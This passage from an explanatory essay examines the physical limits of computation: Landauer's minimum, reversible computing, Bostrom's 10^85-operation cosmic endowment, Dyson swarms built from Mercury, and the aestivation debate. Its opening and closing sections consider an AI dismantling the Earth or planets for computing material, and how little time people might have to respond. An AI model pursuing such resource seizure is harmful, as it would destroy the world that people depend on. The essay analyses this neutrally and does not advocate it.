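So an AI that computed irreversibly would gain nothing by converting the Earth's interior while the planet stayed in one piece. If the AI could take the planet apart, it could spread the material through space as thin sheets. At one kilogram per square metre, they would have about ten billion times the Earth's present surface area. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, roughly what the Sun emits in a week. Power would then become the limit, because that much surface at 300 K would radiate several times the Sun's whole output. The heat argument is therefore a strong objection to a solid computer the size of a planet, but only a weak objection to using up the planet's material.

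### How far present chips are from Landauer's minimum

The LX2 uses about 1.1 × 10<sup>-11</sup> joules for each floating-point operation. A complete machine needs slightly more. KAIROS, a small supercomputer in Toulouse, ranked as the most energy-efficient in TOP500's November 2025 and June 2026 lists. It performed 73.28 billion operations a second per watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), or about 1.4 × 10<sup>-11</sup> joules each.

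These figures can't be compared directly with Landauer's minimum, because one floating-point operation involves many thousands of elementary ones and a lot of data movement. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives a better comparison. It estimates that a transistor in a 5-nanometre chip dissipates about 10<sup>-16</sup> joules per elementary operation, which is about 35,000 times the minimum at room temperature. Irreversible chips can't improve their energy efficiency by more than that factor without running colder.

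Living cells already come much closer to Landauer's minimum. Forming or breaking a covalent bond in a biological molecule involves about 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules, and a hydrogen bond about a tenth as much. Reilly and Lloyd count each such event as an operation, which is generous, because most of a cell's chemistry does no useful computation. But cells do show that molecular parts can work reliably at energies less than a hundred times the minimum.

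### What reversible computing adds

The main reply to the heat argument is that a computer does not have to erase information. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for a reversible step. If such steps also gave off no heat in practice, the whole volume of a planet could compute, and its surface area would hardly limit it.

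Reversible computers still produce waste heat, which limits their speed. In *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how fast a reversible computer could keep running if all that heat had to leave through its surface. The rate grows at best as √(*AV*), where *A* is the computer's surface area and *V* is its volume. For an irreversible computer, it grows only as *A*.

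The square root follows from a simple model. A slow reversible machine wastes more heat per step the faster it runs, much as an object moving through a liquid meets more drag the faster it moves. Suppose the machine has *N* elements that each take *r* steps a second. Its total speed is *Nr*, but its heat output grows as *Nr*<sup>2</sup>, because the heat wasted on each step is proportional to *r*. The surface can shed heat only in proportion to its area *A*, so *r* can grow only as √(*A*/*N*) and the total speed as √(*AN*). Since *N* is proportional to the volume *V*, the total speed grows as √(*AV*). Doubling the radius of a sphere therefore multiplies the speed of an irreversible computer by 4 and that of a reversible one by about 5.7.

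The advantage shrinks for bodies of astronomical size. At the density of water, a solid ball with a radius of more than about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, would collapse under its own gravity. A larger computer would have to be a shell, and its speed would grow as the radius to the power 1.5, and eventually only in proportion to the radius. The Earth's radius is about 60,000 times too small for this limit to apply.

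Earley's example is a ball of molecular machinery one metre in radius. Each element is 10 nanometres across and takes one step a second, forwards or backwards at random. If the surface can shed 500 watts of heat per square metre, the ball can use enough power to push the elements forwards at a net 0.4 steps a second. This net speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, so in a ball the size of the Earth each element would advance about one step every hour and forty minutes. With about 10<sup>45</sup> elements, the ball would make about 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> net steps a second, some 2,000 times the irreversible limit for the same planet.

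In this design the interior does contribute, so an AI with reversible hardware would have a reason to use it. It would have an even better reason to break the planet up, because the same material would run about 2,500 times faster as one-metre balls, spaced widely enough to cool, than as a single planet-sized ball.

| Computer | Operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Lloyd's limit, with all the mass released as energy | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> |
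| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Earth-sized version of Earley's reversible example | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Earth-sized, irreversible, at Landauer's minimum | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Earth-sized, irreversible, with 5-nanometre transistors | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> |

The first and last rows differ by 42 orders of magnitude, so it matters a great deal which of the two senses of "computronium" a writer means.

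### The price of reversibility

The most obvious drawback is that the machine does sequential work slowly. In the Earth-sized example, a million steps, each depending on the one before, would take nearly two centuries. The machine is fast only at work it can divide among enormous numbers of elements.

Memory is a smaller problem. Bennett found that a computer that never erases anything can avoid filling up with leftover results by copying out its answer and then running backwards to clear the rest. According to Reilly and Lloyd, doing this in stages can keep the extra memory to a constant multiple of what an irreversible computer would need. However, the schemes that save the most memory take far more steps.

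Errors are harder to avoid. Fredkin's billiard-ball computer would need no power under ideal conditions, but Earley quotes Bennett's calculation that the changing gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong, and Landauer's principle applies to that information too. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the number of fresh bits needed for corrections grows in proportion to the length of the run, however low the error rate.

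Some faults also arise inside the machine, for example through radioactive decay, and their number grows with volume. Past a certain size, the heat from correcting them takes up all the cooling the surface can provide, and the limit is again proportional to surface area. In the Earth-sized example, each element could suffer at most one fault every five months, even if correcting it required erasing only one bit. Earley's calculation also treats the elements as independent. She described the overhead of making them communicate and share resources as "quite significant, even prohibitive".

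Experiments with reversible hardware are at an early stage. Markov reported that by 2014 researchers had built superconducting circuits that dissipated less than Landauer's minimum at about 4 K, but these apparently could not be scaled up to a useful size. Vaire Computing, a London company where Earley now works, has made a silicon test chip called Ice River. An ordinary chip throws away the energy stored in a gate each time the gate switches. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes how Ice River passes some of that energy back and forth and reuses it, with the power supply on the chip itself.

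The measured saving is modest. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, where anything above 1 is a net gain. That fits the roughly 30 percent cut in power reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the part that recycles energy. Ice River is good evidence that ordinary chip-making methods can produce circuits that recover energy, but it provides little evidence about the molecular machines in Earley's scaling argument, which would have to do better by many orders of magnitude.

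### Whether there is a best arrangement

All these limits count operations, regardless of what the operations are for. In *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* (2011), the physicist Suzanne Gildert argued that this makes the whole idea of computronium a mistake. Like Bradbury, Gildert argued that the best arrangement of matter depends on the task, and that rearranging it also takes resources. A graphics chip with a thousand cores can update a thousand pixels at once, but those cores don't help find the hundredth term of a sequence in which each term depends on the last. Gildert added that all matter already computes something. A helium atom "computes" its own energy levels with far less equipment than any simulation needs, and making it compute something else always takes extra resources.

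One reader of the website Futurismic replied that computronium is the densest computing system anyone can build, which does not require every atom to compute, and complained that Gildert had ignored reversible computing and Lloyd's work. Another accepted that nobody would ever reach the ideal but thought current chips were still far from the best possible use of the available minerals.

The second reply is stronger, and the factor of 35,000 between a transistor and Landauer's minimum supports it. The first corrects Gildert's definition but doesn't answer the main point, because "densest" still doesn't specify what the system should compute. But that point gives little reason to think the Earth would be spared, because hardware well short of the ideal could still be worth building.

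The limit that Markov considered reasonably tight comes from communication. In three dimensions, signals can reach a given point within time *t* only from a volume proportional to *t*<sup>3</sup>. Each processor in that volume can perform a number of steps proportional to *t*, so at most about *t*<sup>4</sup> steps can contribute to the answer. A computation of 10<sup>40</sup> steps therefore takes at least about 10<sup>10</sup> units of time, however many processors it uses. Markov took this result from a 1988 paper by David Fisher. Markov also observed that communication already held back many parallel programs and that wires took up most of the space on a chip.

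Delays are much longer on a planet, since light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter. In that time, a processor running at 1.55 gigahertz, like the LX2, completes about 65 million cycles. An Earth-sized computer would suit a blind search, whose parts seldom need to exchange results, but it would run a long chain of dependent steps no faster than a machine that fits in a room.

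## Bostrom's estimate of what the reachable universe could compute

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that it could support at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations, enough to simulate 10<sup>58</sup> human lives of a century each. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, repeats both totals. The calculation is a chain of multiplications with heavily rounded figures:

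| Quantity | Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach of probes at 99% of the speed of light | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Power captured from each star | 10<sup>26</sup> watts |
| Operations per second for each star | 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Operations per second for all the stars | 10<sup>67</sup> |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10<sup>18</sup> seconds |
| Total operations | 10<sup>85</sup> |
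| Operations needed to simulate one life of 100 years | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Simulated lives | 10<sup>58</sup> |

### Checking the inputs

The number of stars that probes can reach depends on their speed, because the universe's expansion is accelerating and slow probes never catch up with the more distant galaxies. At half the speed of light, Bostrom's figure falls to 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) gives a range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars, assuming that no other civilization has reached them first.

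Both versions draw on work by Armstrong and Sandberg at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), they calculated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. Bostrom's totals imply about 50 billion stars per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the visible universe imply nearly 300 billion, which would make the total six times larger. But *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the mass of the stars within reach of the fastest probes at 1.9 × 10<sup>50</sup> kg, or a little over 10<sup>20</sup> stars of average mass, which is close to Bostrom's number.

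The figure of 10<sup>47</sup> operations a second is roughly the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, divided by Landauer's minimum at room temperature, so it assumes nearly perfect hardware. With today's 5-nanometre transistors, which use about 35,000 times the minimum, the total would drop to about 3 × 10<sup>80</sup>.

Bostrom's 10<sup>18</sup> seconds is 32 billion years, about three times as long as the Sun will last, but most stars are dimmer than the Sun and burn for longer. His power and time multiply to 10<sup>44</sup> joules, close to the 1.2 × 10<sup>44</sup> joules that Sandberg and colleagues estimate a star like the Sun emits in its lifetime. A more serious problem is that the estimate counts every star's entire lifetime. About half the volume the fastest probes could reach is so far away that they would take some 20 billion years or more to arrive, and any Sun-like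 star shining there today will have burned out by then. This probably lowers the total by a small factor, which hardly matters in a number like 10<sup>85</sup>.

### From operations to lives

To convert operations into lives, Bostrom assumes that 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second are enough to emulate a human brain, which means simulating it closely enough that the simulation has the person's mind. Estimates of this kind are usually in floating-point operations, whereas the figure of 10<sup>47</sup> for each star is in elementary operations. If a floating-point operation takes 10,000 elementary ones, the endowment supports 10<sup>54</sup> lives instead of 10<sup>58</sup>.

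Whether software can have experiences affects the number of lives far more than any other input. If it can't, only biological people count, and Bostrom's figure for them is 10<sup>35</sup> lives, assuming that one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. Building rotating space habitats instead of relying on planets would raise the figure to about 10<sup>43</sup>.

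Among the physical inputs, the computing power of each star affects the result most. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates about 10<sup>54</sup> years of human-equivalent life, while Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup> centuries are 10<sup>60</sup> years. Arbital assumes twice as many stars and less computation per brain, but most of the millionfold gap comes from its lower figure for each star's computing power, 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second.

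The total could also be far too low. A star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light, so a civilization that could convert all of that mass into energy would have about 1,500 times as much energy to use. Including gas and dark matter would multiply that by about another 120, although nobody knows how to collect dark matter or convert it into energy.

### Why Bostrom wanted such a number

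Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had made a smaller estimate, covering only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed 10<sup>13</sup> stars, used Bradbury's figure of 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second for each star, and allowed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for each brain. The supercluster could then run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once, so every century of delay in settling it would mean 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. Even if only biological people were counted, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

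Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of their resources, while extinction would waste all of them. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

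The number of lives cancels out of that comparison because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. The conclusion would therefore hold even if 10<sup>58</sup> were wrong by many orders of magnitude. It depends more on moral assumptions. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want speed as well as safety, since faster progress might save some of them from dying of old age.

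### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilization could start collecting the endowment with few resources. They used "exploratory engineering", working out designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

Armstrong and Sandberg's energy source is a Dyson swarm, an idea that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, built around the Sun with material from Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. These beam power back to Mercury, speeding up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the captured energy would reach Mercury, that a tenth of this would go into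 lifting material, and that each batch would take five years to become working collectors. On these figures, Mercury disappears in 31 years, with most of its mass going in the last four. Half the planet, spread over a sphere at the distance of its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The swarm would then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials, and a rocket for slowing down, which makes up nearly all of the probe's weight. A probe that uses nuclear fission to brake from 50% of the speed of light weighs 35 tons at launch. One that uses fusion to brake from 80% weighs 15 tons, and one that uses antimatter to brake from 99% weighs 5 kg. The fusion fleet needs the most energy, which the swarm could supply in six hours. On arrival, each machine would dismantle a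 planet, build another swarm and send copies to the other stars in its galaxy.

The 30-gram machine is the boldest part of the design. Armstrong and Sandberg compared it with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They also repeated the calculation for a 500-ton machine based on a 1980 design. The fusion fleet would then need 11,400 years of the swarm's power instead of six hours, which is still short on a galactic timescale.

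Armstrong and Sandberg named intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade, so they planned to send 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one would survive. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> probes each. The upper figure of 10<sup>20</sup> stars therefore depends on the density of intergalactic dust, which nobody has measured very precisely.

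### Nested shells

Bradbury's design for a computer the size of a solar system, the Matrioshka brain, has several Dyson spheres nested like Russian dolls. The innermost computes with starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The astronomer Jason Wright tested this idea. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, showed that a sphere at temperature *T* around a star of luminosity *L* and surface temperature *T*<sub>*</sub> can perform at most

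*r* = (4*L* / 3*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*<sub>*</sub>)

irreversible operations a second. The second bracket is the efficiency of an ideal heat engine running between the star and the sphere. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat conducted at that temperature.

For a sphere at 300 K around the Sun, the formula gives 1.7 × 10<sup>47</sup>, close to Bostrom's figure. Such a sphere would lie outside the orbit of Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 K and compute less than half as much.

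Wright found little or no advantage in nesting the spheres. At Landauer's minimum, the number of operations a sphere can perform depends on how much more entropy it sends out than it takes in. Each inner sphere's output is the next sphere's input, so in the total, everything cancels except the entropy leaving the outermost sphere and the entropy arriving from the star. One large sphere could therefore perform as many operations as the whole nest with less material.

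A larger sphere is colder and so can perform more operations, but the mass it needs grows quickly. To compute ten times as fast, a sphere has to be about ten times colder, which requires a hundred times the radius and ten thousand times the area. At 30 K, even a layer weighing one kilogram per square metre would need more than four times the mass of Jupiter. Wright concluded that the best use of a limited mass is generally a small, hot sphere. If the mass per square metre is fixed, the optimal radius under his formula is less than twice the star's, where the computers would have to work at about 4,300 K. Real hardware would melt at that temperature, so in practice the sphere could only be as close as its materials could withstand.

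### Whether to wait for the universe to cool

A civilization could also get a colder computer by waiting, because the universe is cooling. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so each erasure would then take less energy. Sandberg and colleagues considered a computer that releases its heat into the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the early universe and is now at about 3 K. As space expands, this temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years and then level off at 2.67 × 10<sup>-30</sup> K. A joule would then be enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it is today. The energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation then than all the energy in the observable universe could now.

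They offered this as a possible reason why astronomers see no aliens. Older civilizations might have claimed their territory long ago and then gone dormant, or "aestivated", as some animals do through a hot summer.

The full gain would be very hard to get, because computing warms the computer. By their figures, a civilization the size of a supercluster running near 10<sup>-30</sup> K would have to wait 10<sup>17</sup> years after each erasure for the heat to escape. If protons decay after about 10<sup>33</sup> years, the civilization would have to use up its ordinary matter before then. Using it that fast would warm the computer to 7.6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> K, so the gain over computing at today's 3 K would be a factor of about 400,000.

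Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization gains nothing by postponing its computation in this way. They disagree with Sandberg and colleagues about where the entropy from erased bits can go. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy, so all the entropy has to go into the background radiation, at whatever temperature the radiation has at the time. Bennett and colleagues point out that the universe is full of matter that could absorb the entropy.

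Suppose a civilization has one hot body and one cold body. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a machine that clears a computer's memory by moving its disorder into the cold body, until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased by then equals the bodies' original negentropy, the gap between their starting entropy and the most they could have with the same total energy. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation, so it is the same today as in a trillion years.

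Waiting does pay once all the matter within reach has settled to a single temperature. The only resource left is then the difference between the matter and the cooling background. Matter with heat capacity *C* at temperature *T<sub>R</sub>*, against a background at *T*, can pay for

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T<sub>R</sub>*/*T* − 1 − ln(*T<sub>R</sub>*/*T*))

erasures. If the matter is at 300 K, waiting for the background to fall from 3 K to 0.003 K multiplies *N* by about 1,060. A civilization that used the difference at once, and then exploited each small further drop as it came, would get almost nothing after the first round.

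Bennett and colleagues therefore leave open a large gain in the distant future, but deny that a civilization must stay inactive until then to get it. It could use up the negentropy that exists now and save the lukewarm matter left over for later. This is the better argument, although it relies on almost perfectly reversible engines and on keeping heat from leaking away for a very long time. On either account, a swarm that radiates at 300 K into space at 3 K, as in Bostrom's estimate, wastes a great deal. Both accounts also favour taking control of matter early. Bennett and colleagues include even matter with no usable energy today, because it will become useful once the background is colder.

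### How long the engineering would take

All these calculations assume working machines. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that hardly anyone has studied how hard such machines would be for AIs to develop. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-improving population of AIs to have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs will quickly become far better than human experts. Whether enough expert labour could then produce a starship in two years is a separate question, which depends on how hard the starship is to develop.

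They propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs are like, including how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

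Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by reasoning from a weaker AI. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, they argue, a billion smarter ones could too. They also cite successes of exploratory engineering, which they admit are cherry-picked. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

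The only public example they know of is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double in a matter of weeks. A whole economy would grow more slowly. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without new breakthroughs. Growth is slower because solar panels need factories, mines and transport, and *The AI industrial explosion* explains that the whole economy's growth is limited by the time any one sector takes to replace its own capital, including everything it buys in.

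In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the collectors have to double about 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to a full sphere. Their 31-year timeline implies a doubling every seven months. At Binder's rate for a whole economy, the sphere would take 55 years. If the collectors could double every four weeks, it would take a little over four years.

None of these figures includes the time needed to develop a factory that can build copies of itself from Mercury's rock. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed people a few millennia to develop AI and self-replicating machines, and did not consider how much sooner AIs could do it. Developing them sooner would barely change the 10<sup>85</sup> figure, since Bostrom estimates that a thousand-year delay loses only about a millionth of the endowment. The timing matters much more to people on Earth, who might have many generations or only a few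 years to respond to such a project.
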